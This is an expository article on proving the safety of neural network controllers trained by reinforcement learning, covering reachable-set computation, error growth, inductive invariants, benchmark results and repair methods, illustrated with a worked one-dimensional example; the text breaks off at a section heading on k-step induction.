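# Verifying the safety of neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning over long and infinite horizons

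## The controller, its environment and what it means to be safe for ever

A controller is the part of a machine or program that repeatedly reads the current situation and picks the next action, such as how hard a car brakes, which thruster a spacecraft fires, or how fast a computer sends data into a crowded network. Engineers have long written controllers as formulas, but they now also train neural networks for the job, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a training program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the network towards the actions that earn more reward. Such networks can perform very well, but nobody can tell from looking at a few thousand numerical weights what a network will output in a situation that never came up in training.

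Formal verification aims to settle that kind of question by mathematical proof. For a controller, the proof must cover every situation in which the machine may start and every moment afterwards, and a cruise control or a network connection has no fixed end time. Direct methods compute all the situations the machine could be in at each successive time step, and they lose precision as the steps add up. Inductive methods prove a property of a single step or subtask, and that argument can then be repeated without limit. Both need an exact definition of "safe".

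### The closed loop

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(t) is a list of numbers describing the machine and its surroundings at step t, such as positions, speeds and angles. The policy π is the function that maps a state to an action; here it is a neural network, and "controller" is another word for it. The environment is a function f that takes the state, the action and a disturbance w(t) and gives the next state:

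x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

The disturbance w(t) represents everything the model leaves out, such as gusts of wind and uneven friction. It is bounded, meaning that w(t) can take any value in a fixed set W but none outside it. The policy and environment together form a closed loop, because each action affects the policy's next input. The system may start in any state in a set X₀, and a second set, B, contains the unsafe states. A trajectory is the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), … that follows from one starting state and one sequence of disturbances.

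Adaptive cruise control illustrates these symbols. In the version tested in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021), a lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second and a neural network controls the car behind. Ten times a second, the network chooses whether to speed up or slow down, each at 1 metre per second squared. It receives the gap between the cars and its own car's speed. In one variant, each measurement has an error of up to 0.05, which requires a small change to the formula because the policy then acts on a slightly wrong state. B contains every state in which the gap is zero or less. A policy that always brakes is trivially safe, as Bacci and colleagues point out, so the reward also has to make the car keep up. Any proof is about the model f, so it does not carry over to a real car whose brakes respond more slowly than those in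 f.

### Safety, liveness and reach-avoid

The closed loop is safe if, for every initial state in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances from W, the state x(t) lies outside B at every step t. This is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, as opposed to a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as a spacecraft docking.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact for computer programs, and its definitions apply here unchanged. If a trajectory breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A finite trajectory is therefore enough to show a violation, such as one that begins at a given start state, undergoes some disturbances and crashes at step 412. With a liveness property, any finite trajectory can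 still be extended to one that satisfies it. A spacecraft that has not docked after ten thousand steps might dock at the next one, so only an infinite trajectory that never reaches the goal counts as a violation. A finite argument can still prove such a violation. In a control loop without disturbances, for example, a state that recurs exactly will recur for ever, and if the goal does not lie on that cycle, the system will never reach it. Adding a deadline turns docking into a safety property, because a trajectory of 200 steps can refute "the spacecraft docks within 200 steps".

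Every safety violation occurs after a finite number of steps, which helps someone looking for a crash much more than someone trying to exclude one. In general, there is no known limit on the length of the shortest crashing trajectory, so a proof for the first thousand steps does not rule out a crash at step 1,001.

Many control tasks require both safety and liveness. A reach-avoid task has a goal set G in addition to B, and every trajectory from X₀ must enter G at some step and stay out of B. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) study a spacecraft controller and define the task so that trajectories must avoid unsafe states at all times, including after they reach G. More generally, Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of trajectories is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness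 property.

### What high reward leaves open

Reinforcement learning does not aim at either kind of property directly. Its objective, in the standard form that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, is the expected sum of the rewards that a policy collects. For tasks without a fixed end the sum usually carries a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

expected value of r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …

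Discounting keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite but gives the distant future almost no weight. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the sum effectively covers about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps for the common choice γ = 0.99. With this γ, a crash at step 500 has less than one hundredth of the weight of a crash at the start.

An expectation is also a poor way to detect rare events. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points and happens from one starting state in a million. It lowers the expected return by a thousandth of a point, which is too little to notice in a noisy training run, but the policy is still unsafe. Changing the horizon does not fix this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the long-run average reward as an alternative to discounting for tasks that never end, but a single crash from which the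 simulator recovers does not change that average.

Training also happens in episodes, runs of limited length after which the simulator resets. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, and included the remaining time in the network's input. The robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end. It would have fallen over had the simulation continued, but the policy was excellent by its objective, which counted nothing after the time limit. When Pardo and colleagues instead treated the limit as an interruption, and added an estimate of future reward at the point where each episode stopped, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. Policies can therefore generalise far beyond the length of their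 episodes, but neither a policy's score nor one very long run can establish that it does so from every starting state.

More simulation makes it less likely that a failure is missed but cannot rule one out. If a policy fails with probability p on a randomly drawn start, then N independent runs all come out safe with probability (1−p)^N, which stays close to 1 as long as N is small compared with 1/p. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives a real example. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers computed a very large table of turn advisories and compressed it into 45 neural networks. These networks were not trained by reinforcement learning, but they run in the same kind of closed loop, with a new advisory every second. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight ahead, and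 simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch contained 17 near-collisions on average in level flight, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were also closing vertically. The second figure amounts to seven near-collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. They ran these simulations only for comparison with their own method, which searches backwards from the collision states over the whole operating range. It had already found confirmed failures of the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the system turned the aircraft back into the path of an intruder it had been moving away from.

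The cruise control experiments of Bacci and colleagues, which did use networks trained by reinforcement learning, support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Under the simpler of their two reward functions, they attempted a proof only for agents that averaged a score of 1,000 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, which means no crash in any test episode. With exact sensors and five minutes allowed for each agent, they proved 20 of 22 safe for unlimited time. With the small measurement error, they proved only 5 of 22 safe. The method did not determine whether the remaining agents were safe.

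### What a network verifier answers

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, and tries to decide whether P(x) implies Q(N(x)) for every input x. It usually does this by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If none exists, the property holds.

The difficulty lies in the nonlinear parts of the network. Most of the networks in this field use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Once one has fixed, for each ReLU, which of the two cases applies, the whole network is a linear function and the search for a counterexample is a routine linear program. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built one of the first verifiers that could often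 avoid most of this splitting, and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions one can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in that argument and repaired them. They showed, too, that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. (Strictly, this is the complexity of finding a counterexample; proving that none exists is the complementary problem.)

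NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have become far faster in practice. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, for control engineers. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If that fails, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the input region into smaller boxes and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

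All this concerns one call of the network. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Five years later, Bak and Tran found collisions in the same early prototype. The two results are consistent because a statement about a single advisory leaves out how far the aircraft turns in one second, what the next advisory will be, and whether the turn comes soon enough.

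A verifier can also check the policy and its environment together. Li and colleagues describe how verifiers such as theirs accept the policy and the dynamics as one function from x(t) to x(t+1). Chaining T copies of this function covers T steps, but a network with 300 ReLUs then becomes a problem with 30,000 ReLUs at a horizon of 100. Mandal and colleagues identify this unrolling as the reason verifiers struggle with properties that extend over time. Using bounds at each step instead of the exact computation takes less compute, but the approximation error can grow from step to step. With either method, the result covers only T steps.

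### Inductive invariants

A question about one step can still settle the matter for all time, provided that its conclusion restores its own premise. The tool for this is an inductive invariant, a set I of states that meets three conditions, given here in the form of Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, with the disturbance added:

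1. I contains every starting state: X₀ ⊆ I.
2. I is closed under one step: if x is in I and w is in W, then f(x, π(x), w) is in I.
3. I excludes every unsafe state: I and B have no element in common.

The state is in I at step 0 by the first condition and stays in I from each step to the next by the second, so it is in I at every step. It is therefore never in B, by the third condition.

Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter that starts at 0, counts up to 3 and jumps back to 0, where the safe values are 0 to 3. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, so checking four transitions proves that the counter stays safe for ever. The set of all non-negative whole numbers meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The set {0, 1, 2} fails the second, because 2 leads to 3. In another version of the example, a neural network decides when to reset the counter, so the second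 condition, which is normally the hard one to check, depends on both the network and the environment.

Every safe closed loop has an inductive invariant, because the set of all its reachable states is one, but usually nobody can write that set down. A useful invariant has to be simple enough to describe and check, large enough to be closed under the step, and small enough to avoid B.

### A running example

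A system with one number as its state is enough to compare the methods. Write x for the current state, x′ for the next one and u for the action:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

There is no disturbance. With u = 0, the state would grow by 20% at every step. The policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of two ReLUs, the mirror image of a small network that Katz and colleagues used to explain their algorithm. The first term is −x when x is positive, the second is −x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. The network therefore computes u = −x, and the closed loop is x′ = 0.2x. The system starts anywhere in the interval [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe if |x| > 1.

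## Computing reachable states step by step, and why the error grows

The running example is safe because its closed loop x′ = 0.2x shrinks the state at every step. A verification tool is given the network and the dynamics 1.2x + u separately, not this combined formula, and has to compute from them which states the system can reach.

### One step of the computation

Direct methods compute with whole sets of states. Let R(t) be the true reachable set, meaning all states the closed loop can be in at step t. An over-approximation, or enclosure, is a simpler set S(t) that contains R(t) and perhaps some states that never occur. The computation begins with S(0) = X₀ and repeats four operations:

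1. Describe the current states by an enclosure S(t) of a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over S(t), which gives a set containing every action the policy can choose there.
3. Push the states, the actions and the disturbances through f.
4. Enclose the result in a simple shape again. This is S(t+1).

If S(t) contains R(t) and no operation loses a state, then S(t+1) contains R(t+1), so the containment holds at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give this argument for their own method, which returns PROVEN if the enclosures meet the specification and UNKNOWN otherwise. A user can rely on PROVEN. UNKNOWN carries no information, because it occurs for unsafe systems and also for safe ones whose enclosures are too large. (Vehicles also move between two decisions, so for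 dynamics given by differential equations most tools enclose the motion within each control period too. The resulting chain of enclosures is a flowpipe.)

Intervals are the simplest enclosure, but on the running example they give the answer UNKNOWN from the first step. The state starts in [−1, 1], and the network's output over that interval is also [−1, 1]. Adding the two ranges gives 1.2·[−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2.2, 2.2], whereas the true set is [−0.2, 0.2]. The sum includes the case x = 1, u = 1, which never happens because the network outputs −1 at x = 1. Two separate intervals cannot record that u = −x. Each further step multiplies the computed radius by 2.2, so after ten steps it is about 2,656, while the true radius has shrunk to about 0.0000001.

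### Enclosures that keep the link between state and action

A zonotope expresses every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared factors, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. If the state is x = ε and the action is u = −ε, with the same ε, then 1.2x + u = 0.2ε, which preserves the cancellation. A ReLU is not linear, so the tool must replace it with a linear function plus an error band. For inputs z between −r and r, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + r/2. Applying these bounds to both neurons in the example gives u = −x with an error of at most r/2 either way, so the new radius is 0.2r + 0.5r = 0.7r. This is still a large overestimate, but the enclosure now shrinks by 30% per step and stays inside the safe range.

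The main tools differ in how much of this link they keep:

| Enclosure | What it stores | Link between state and action | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval or box | a lower and an upper limit for each variable | none | immrax, which adds linear network bounds |
| Zonotope | a centre plus vectors multiplied by shared factors | linear, with an error band per undecided ReLU | JuliaReach, for the network |
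| Star set | the same, with linear inequalities on the factors | exact for ReLU networks, if the tool splits cases | NNV |
| Taylor model | a polynomial plus an interval for the remainder | polynomial | Flow*, Verisig; JuliaReach, for the dynamics |
| Polynomial zonotope | a polynomial in the shared factors | polynomial | CORA |

Star sets can be exact because their inequalities let a tool cut a set at the point where a ReLU changes from one case to the other. In the example, this yields one piece with x ≥ 0 and one with x ≤ 0, and u = −x holds exactly on each. However, each cut adds another case to track. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which store the cases as yes-or-no variables inside a single set. The complexity of the exact sets grows in proportion to the number of undecided ReLUs, which depends on the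 size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of time steps.

Taylor models suit curved dynamics because adding, multiplying or composing two of them gives another Taylor model. Flow* is a widely used program for computing with them. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, solves a simple differential equation. Verisig uses this property to translate the whole network into a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between differential equations, so that Flow* can process the policy and the machine together. CROWN-Reach instead takes linear bounds on the network from the α,β-CROWN family of methods and combines them with Flow*'s Taylor models. Li and colleagues explain that these bounds are much tighter than plain intervals because the computation runs backwards from the output to the input and preserves linear dependence.

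Raising the degree of a polynomial approximation does not always tighten the enclosure. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near one point, but the enclosure may extend far from it. Xie and Alanwar show this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree makes it worse. With Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole interval, the enclosure is 1.3 times the true width. In their closed-loop tests, switching to Chebyshev polynomials was enough to turn some UNKNOWN results into PROVEN. The switch makes no difference where the dynamics are already polynomial.

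### Unrolling the loop for a solver

Unrolling chains one copy of the loop per time step into a single formula for a solver, so it needs no intermediate enclosures. The formula keeps every dependence, but the solver has to handle many possible cases. Ten steps of the running example contain 20 ReLUs, each active or inactive, which gives about a million possible combinations. Only two of them occur when x starts at a nonzero value, because x never changes sign. Larger networks seldom have a structure that rules out so many combinations.

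Many methods lie between the two extremes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete reachability analysis, which encloses the states again after every step, from symbolic reachability analysis, which encodes k steps together. Both use mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A tool can also encode a block of several steps together, enclose the resulting states and start the next block from that enclosure. Longer blocks lose less precision but take more computation.

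### How fast the error can grow

Let e(T) be the largest distance from any point of S(T) to the nearest state that is truly reachable at step T. Suppose that one step of the closed loop takes two states a distance d apart to states at most L·d apart, and that the approximations made in one step add an error of at most δ. An error already present at step T can then grow by the factor L, and the new error comes on top:

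e(T+1) ≤ L·e(T) + δ, with e(0) = 0

Applying this repeatedly gives e(1) ≤ δ, e(2) ≤ δ(1 + L), e(3) ≤ δ(1 + L + L²) and so on. For L ≠ 1 the geometric sum is

e(T) ≤ δ(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 1.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 1.16 at 50 steps and about 138 at 100. If distances are in metres, an enclosure with an error of 1.16 might still be useful on an open road, but one with an error of 138 would be worthless. Better arithmetic helps little, since making δ ten times smaller gains only about 24 steps.

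When L = 1, the bound grows linearly, as δT. When L is below 1, the closed loop brings neighbouring states closer together, so earlier errors shrink and the bound never exceeds δ/(1 − L), however long the system runs. For L = 0.9 and the same δ, this limit is 0.01.

The derivation treats δ as a constant, but wider sets are harder to approximate, so δ grows with the enclosure. This is why intervals fail on the running example even though L is only 0.2. For a set of radius r, interval arithmetic adds an error of 2r, so each step multiplies the radius by 0.2 + 2 = 2.2. The zonotope adds 0.5r, which multiplies the radius by 0.7. Even a stable system therefore needs a good enclosure. The value of L also depends on how distance is measured, and a loop that converges in the long run can increase the distance between states during a single step.

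### Splitting the starting set

One remedy is to cut X₀ into smaller boxes and run the computation separately for each. If every run is safe, so is the whole starting set. On a small box, more ReLUs have inputs of only one sign and need no error band, and curved functions are closer to straight lines.

In the running example, splitting the initial set once at zero is enough for the zonotope. On [0, 1] the first ReLU passes its input through and the second outputs zero, so u = −x. The next set is [0, 0.2] and the sign never changes, so the two runs together give the exact reachable set at every step. For intervals, splitting only delays the failure, because the radius of each piece still grows by a factor of 2.2 per step. Keeping all the enclosures in the safe range takes about 2,656 pieces for ten steps and about 7 million for twenty.

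This is the computation needed for a single state variable. Splitting each of n variables into k pieces gives kⁿ boxes, so ten pieces per variable make 100 boxes in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Tools reduce this number by splitting only the variables that matter most. CROWN-Reach, for example, splits four of a quadrotor's 12 state variables, into 8, 8, 8 and 2 parts, which still makes 1,024 boxes.

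### How far bounded verification reaches

The quadrotor is one of 12 benchmarks in an annual comparison of tools for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results, for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on the same 64-core machine. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Several of them learned by imitating a conventional controller, while the docking controller and the ordinary navigation controller come from reinforcement learning. A selection:

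| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | all four tools prove it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | three tools prove it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s; JuliaReach unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 825 s; CORA unknown |
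| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s; JuliaReach cannot prove it |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | all four tools prove it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no tool proves it |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 500 | CORA only, on a reduced starting set, in 227 s |

No tool proved a property over more than 50 control steps for a full starting set. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of balancing take 500 steps. CORA succeeded on this problem only with the starting range of each variable reduced to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the many control steps make the enclosures too loose for most tools, which would be consistent with the error bound.

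They attribute the docking failure to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. The specification is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. CORA's results also point to error growth, because the simulated trajectories look stable while the computed reachable set explodes. JuliaReach could prove the property in about 7 seconds once the range of starting speeds was halved.

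Verification time can depend heavily on the policy. The two navigation controllers steer the same simulated robot past the same obstacle, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds for the ordinary controller, compared with 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier, with NNV as a fifth tool. The four tools used in both years proved, refuted and left unsolved almost the same instances. Some proofs became faster, and JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

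Reachable sets can sometimes be computed even when the state space is large. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, report experiments with up to 72 dimensions. They restrict their Taylor models to linear or nearly linear polynomials, whose size grows only with the square of the dimension, and run many of them in parallel on a graphics processor. They also penalize large reachable sets during training. Their planner uses the enclosures over a limited horizon and then plans again from the current state, so it does not have to propagate the same enclosures through the whole task. They, too, note that repeated propagation accumulates error over long horizons.

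### Training a policy for a longer proof

If the policy affects how quickly enclosures grow, training can aim for a policy whose enclosures stay small. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) does this with three techniques.

The first is a curriculum over the horizon. Training starts from a policy produced by an existing safe reinforcement learning method and aims to make it provably safe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on up to K. In each phase, a verifier bounds the states reachable at the current step from every cell of a grid over X₀. Any overlap between these bounds and the unsafe set adds a penalty to the training loss. Because training on later steps could undo safety at earlier ones, the method keeps a list of cells that came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps and continues to train on them.

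The second technique, incremental verification, keeps memory use manageable. The function from x(0) to x(K) is a network K times as deep as one step, and computing gradients through its bounds soon takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into blocks and use the bounds at the end of one block as the input to the next. The gradient computation then covers only the last block.

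Finally, they allow several policies. After training, they verify the policy over all K steps, group the starting cells that failed by the constraint they might violate, and fine-tune a separate copy for each group. When the system starts, it looks up the policy verified for its starting state. The planar quadrotor needed four policies among fixed obstacles and two among moving ones, and lane following needed only one.

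The table gives the number of steps for which the verifier could prove the entire starting set safe:

| Task | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

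The measure is strict because the count ends if any part of the starting set is unproved. In lane following, the verifier could prove the other methods' policies safe for 80 steps on 88 to 99.8% of the starting cells. On the vehicle task, the other policies were actually unsafe, with violations from roughly 6 to 12% of sampled starts, so no verifier could have proved them safe. The longer proofs sometimes came at the expense of performance. In lane following, the average reward was 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the other methods. All of these proofs apply to dynamics modeled by ReLU networks, which were trained to approximate the physical equations.

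### Repairing a policy where its proof fails

Retraining changes a policy everywhere, including where it was already safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to decide which actions to change. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. This makes step 2 of the reachability computation trivial, because the action within each cell is known exactly.

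ReachECO computes reachable boxes forwards until one could enter the unsafe set. It then looks for another action that keeps that box safe. If there is none, for example because a car is already going too fast, the search moves back one step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then moves back again and looks for three, and so on. Since each cell can hold only one action, a constraint solver reconciles the changes needed to fix different failures. The forward computation then resumes from the earliest step that the repair affects. If no combination works, the result is UNKNOWN.

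In the spacecraft docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers for the whole manoeuvre until docking, which took more than 850 steps, and from a larger starting region than the competition's. The competition tools had failed on 40 steps. However, Kresse and colleagues trained new controllers of the cell-based type, so the competition's own network remains unproved. Verification and repair together took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no change, and another needed new actions in 5 cells. The third, which had failed from about a quarter of sampled starts, needed new actions in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

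Kresse and colleagues also repaired the controller of a simulated car. The car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. The proof succeeded after 42 seconds, with 39 cells changed. Sampled runs almost never visit some of these cells, and Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the danger there was real or came from loose enclosures. On a cruise control task, the reachable sets of all five repaired controllers stopped growing within 200 steps, so their proofs hold for unlimited time. All three tasks have few state variables, and deep backward searches come to require a lot of computation. Kresse and colleagues name systems with more state variables as the main open challenge.

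### Step K + 1

A K-step proof can hold even if every starting state leads to a crash at step K + 1. In the cruise control task of Bacci and colleagues, a car half a metre behind the lead car and travelling 10 metres per second faster still counts as safe, even though it will hit the lead car within a tenth of a second whatever the policy does. An enclosure S(K) can contain such states and still pass the check.

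Wu and colleagues ran their policies for 500 steps from ten million sampled starts per task and saw no violation. These tests make it plausible, but do not prove, that the policies stay safe well beyond the proved 15 to 80 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than one for unlimited time. A user cannot extend the guarantee by applying the K-step proof again at step K, because the proof covers only trajectories that start in X₀, and the system may be outside X₀ by then.

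## Proof by induction over one step or several

If a system that starts in a given set is always back in that set after K steps, a safety proof for those K steps can be repeated indefinitely. An inductive invariant I has this property with K = 1. Errors cannot build up, because each step of the argument starts from I rather than from the enclosure computed in the previous step. Proving that I is closed under one step is still hard when a neural network chooses the action.

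### Why one step is hard to check

As a logical formula, the condition reads

(Inv ∧ network ∧ environment) ⇒ Inv′

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". Inv stands for "the current state lies in I", "network" for "the action is the policy's output in that state", "environment" for "the next state follows from that state and action", and Inv′ for "the next state lies in I". Two kinds of tool look suitable for checking it, and Zhou and Tripakis explain why neither was enough on its own.

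An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic. Here it would search for a state in I whose successor lies outside I. SMT solvers accept almost any description of an environment, including case distinctions and noise, but they soon run out of time on the many ReLU cases.

A network verifier can handle many more ReLUs, but it only accepts separate conditions on the network's input and output. Suppose an object at position x moves to x + 0.1a when the network outputs a. Whether the new position lies in I depends on both the input and the output, and verifiers in 2023 did not accept such a condition. Zhou and Tripakis also tried to build the environment into the network as extra layers, but the verifiers did not support adding a network's input to its output. Noise was another obstacle, because a network always gives the same output for the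 same input.

Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN partly remove this difficulty because they can treat the policy and the environment as one function. Dividing the check is still useful when the environment contains logic that a network verifier cannot represent.

### A bridge between network and environment

Zhou and Tripakis replace the single condition with two:

(Inv ∧ network) ⇒ Bridge

(Bridge ∧ environment) ⇒ Inv′

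Bridge is a new statement about states and actions. A network verifier can check the first condition, which does not involve the environment, and an SMT solver can check the second, which contains no ReLUs. Together, the two conditions imply the original one. Whenever the original condition holds, a bridge exists, because "Inv ∧ network" is one, but that bridge does not help because it turns the second condition back into the original problem. A useful bridge has to be much simpler than the network but precise enough to prove the second condition.

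The obvious candidate is a statement about the actions alone, such as "the action is between −1 and 1". Zhou and Tripakis show that this can fail even for a tiny system, using the network-controlled version of their counter. An output of 0 or more resets the counter, and any other output raises it by one. The network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3, so the set {0, 1, 2, 3} is closed. The most precise such statement is "the output is −1 or 1". It allows an output of −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4, outside the set, and any weaker statement allows this too.

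The action-only bridge fails for the same reason plain intervals did on the running example. The fix is to include states as well as actions in the bridge: "the counter is at 0, 1 or 2 and the output is −1, or the counter is at 3 and the output is 1".

### Splitting the set until the check succeeds

Zhou and Tripakis give an algorithm that builds such a bridge automatically. It keeps a queue of cells, which at first contains only the whole set I, and repeats four steps:

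1. Take a cell p from the queue and let a network verifier compute a range ψ that contains every action the policy chooses in p.
2. Ask an SMT solver whether every state in p, combined with every action in ψ, leads into I. If so, the pair (p, ψ) becomes part of the bridge and the cell is finished.
3. If not, ask the solver whether every such combination leads out of I. If so, stop, because I is not closed.
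4. If neither is true, cut p in half along every dimension and put the pieces in the queue.

Once the queue is empty, I is closed. The first condition needs no separate check, because the cells cover I and each ψ contains all the actions for its cell.

Step 3 is a falsification test that succeeds only if every combination of state and action leads out of I, because the real combination must then lead out too. One combination that leads out is not enough, since the policy may never choose that action in that state.

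In the running example, the step is x′ = 1.2x + u, the network computes u = −x, and the candidate is I = [−1, 1]. With plain interval bounds, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Cell | Range of u | Range of x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2.2, 2.2] | undecided, split |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1.2] | undecided, split |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 0.6] | inside I |
| [0.5, 1] | [−1, −0.5] | [−0.4, 0.7] | inside I |

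The negative half is the same with the signs reversed, so four quarters are enough to prove that the state stays in [−1, 1] forever. The forward computation with the same intervals needed thousands of pieces for only ten steps. In the inductive proof, the error of one step only has to fit into the gap between the true next states, [−0.2, 0.2], and the edge of I.

As an example of the falsification test, suppose that a faulty policy always outputs 0, so that x′ = 1.2x. The cells [0, 1], [0.5, 1] and [0.75, 1] are all undecided. The next cell, [0.875, 1], maps to [1.05, 1.2], which lies entirely outside I, so the algorithm stops.

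The algorithm also never stops on some systems. If the policy were u = −0.2x, the state would never change, so the set I would be closed. But for a cell of width h next to the edge at 1, interval bounds give a largest next state of 1 + 0.2h. This exceeds 1 however small h is, so the algorithm would keep splitting cells forever. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that their algorithm may not terminate, although it did in all their experiments.

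### What the divided check achieved

The experiments used a simple navigation task, which Zhou and Tripakis call a 2D maze. A network trained by reinforcement learning moves an object towards a goal and has to keep it inside a rectangle, with x between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant was a slightly smaller rectangle, with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. In a second version of the task, an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scales every movement. They trained a network of each of nine sizes for each version and compared the divided check with the SMT solver Z3 working on the undivided formula. Some of the results:

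| Network | Z3 alone | Divided check | Z3 alone, noisy movement | Divided check, noisy movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | over 1 hour | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 128 | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (refuted) | over 1 hour | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 1024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | over 1 hour | 5.2 s |

Z3 alone took more than an hour on every network larger than 2 × 56 (two layers of 56 neurons), while the slowest divided check took 5.2 seconds. The time a divided check takes depends on how many splits the bounds require, and larger networks do not always need more. Without noise, the 2 × 512 network needed 60 splits and the 2 × 1024 network needed 38.

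For the 2 × 128 network without noise, the refutation shows only that the candidate is not an invariant. Some state in the smaller rectangle leads out of it, but the object may never reach that state. Even if it does, it may remain safe, because the safe region extends a little beyond the rectangle on every side. The controller may well be safe, and a different invariant might prove it.

The task was easy because Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate by hand and the state had only two variables, which kept the number of cells small.

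### Induction over k steps

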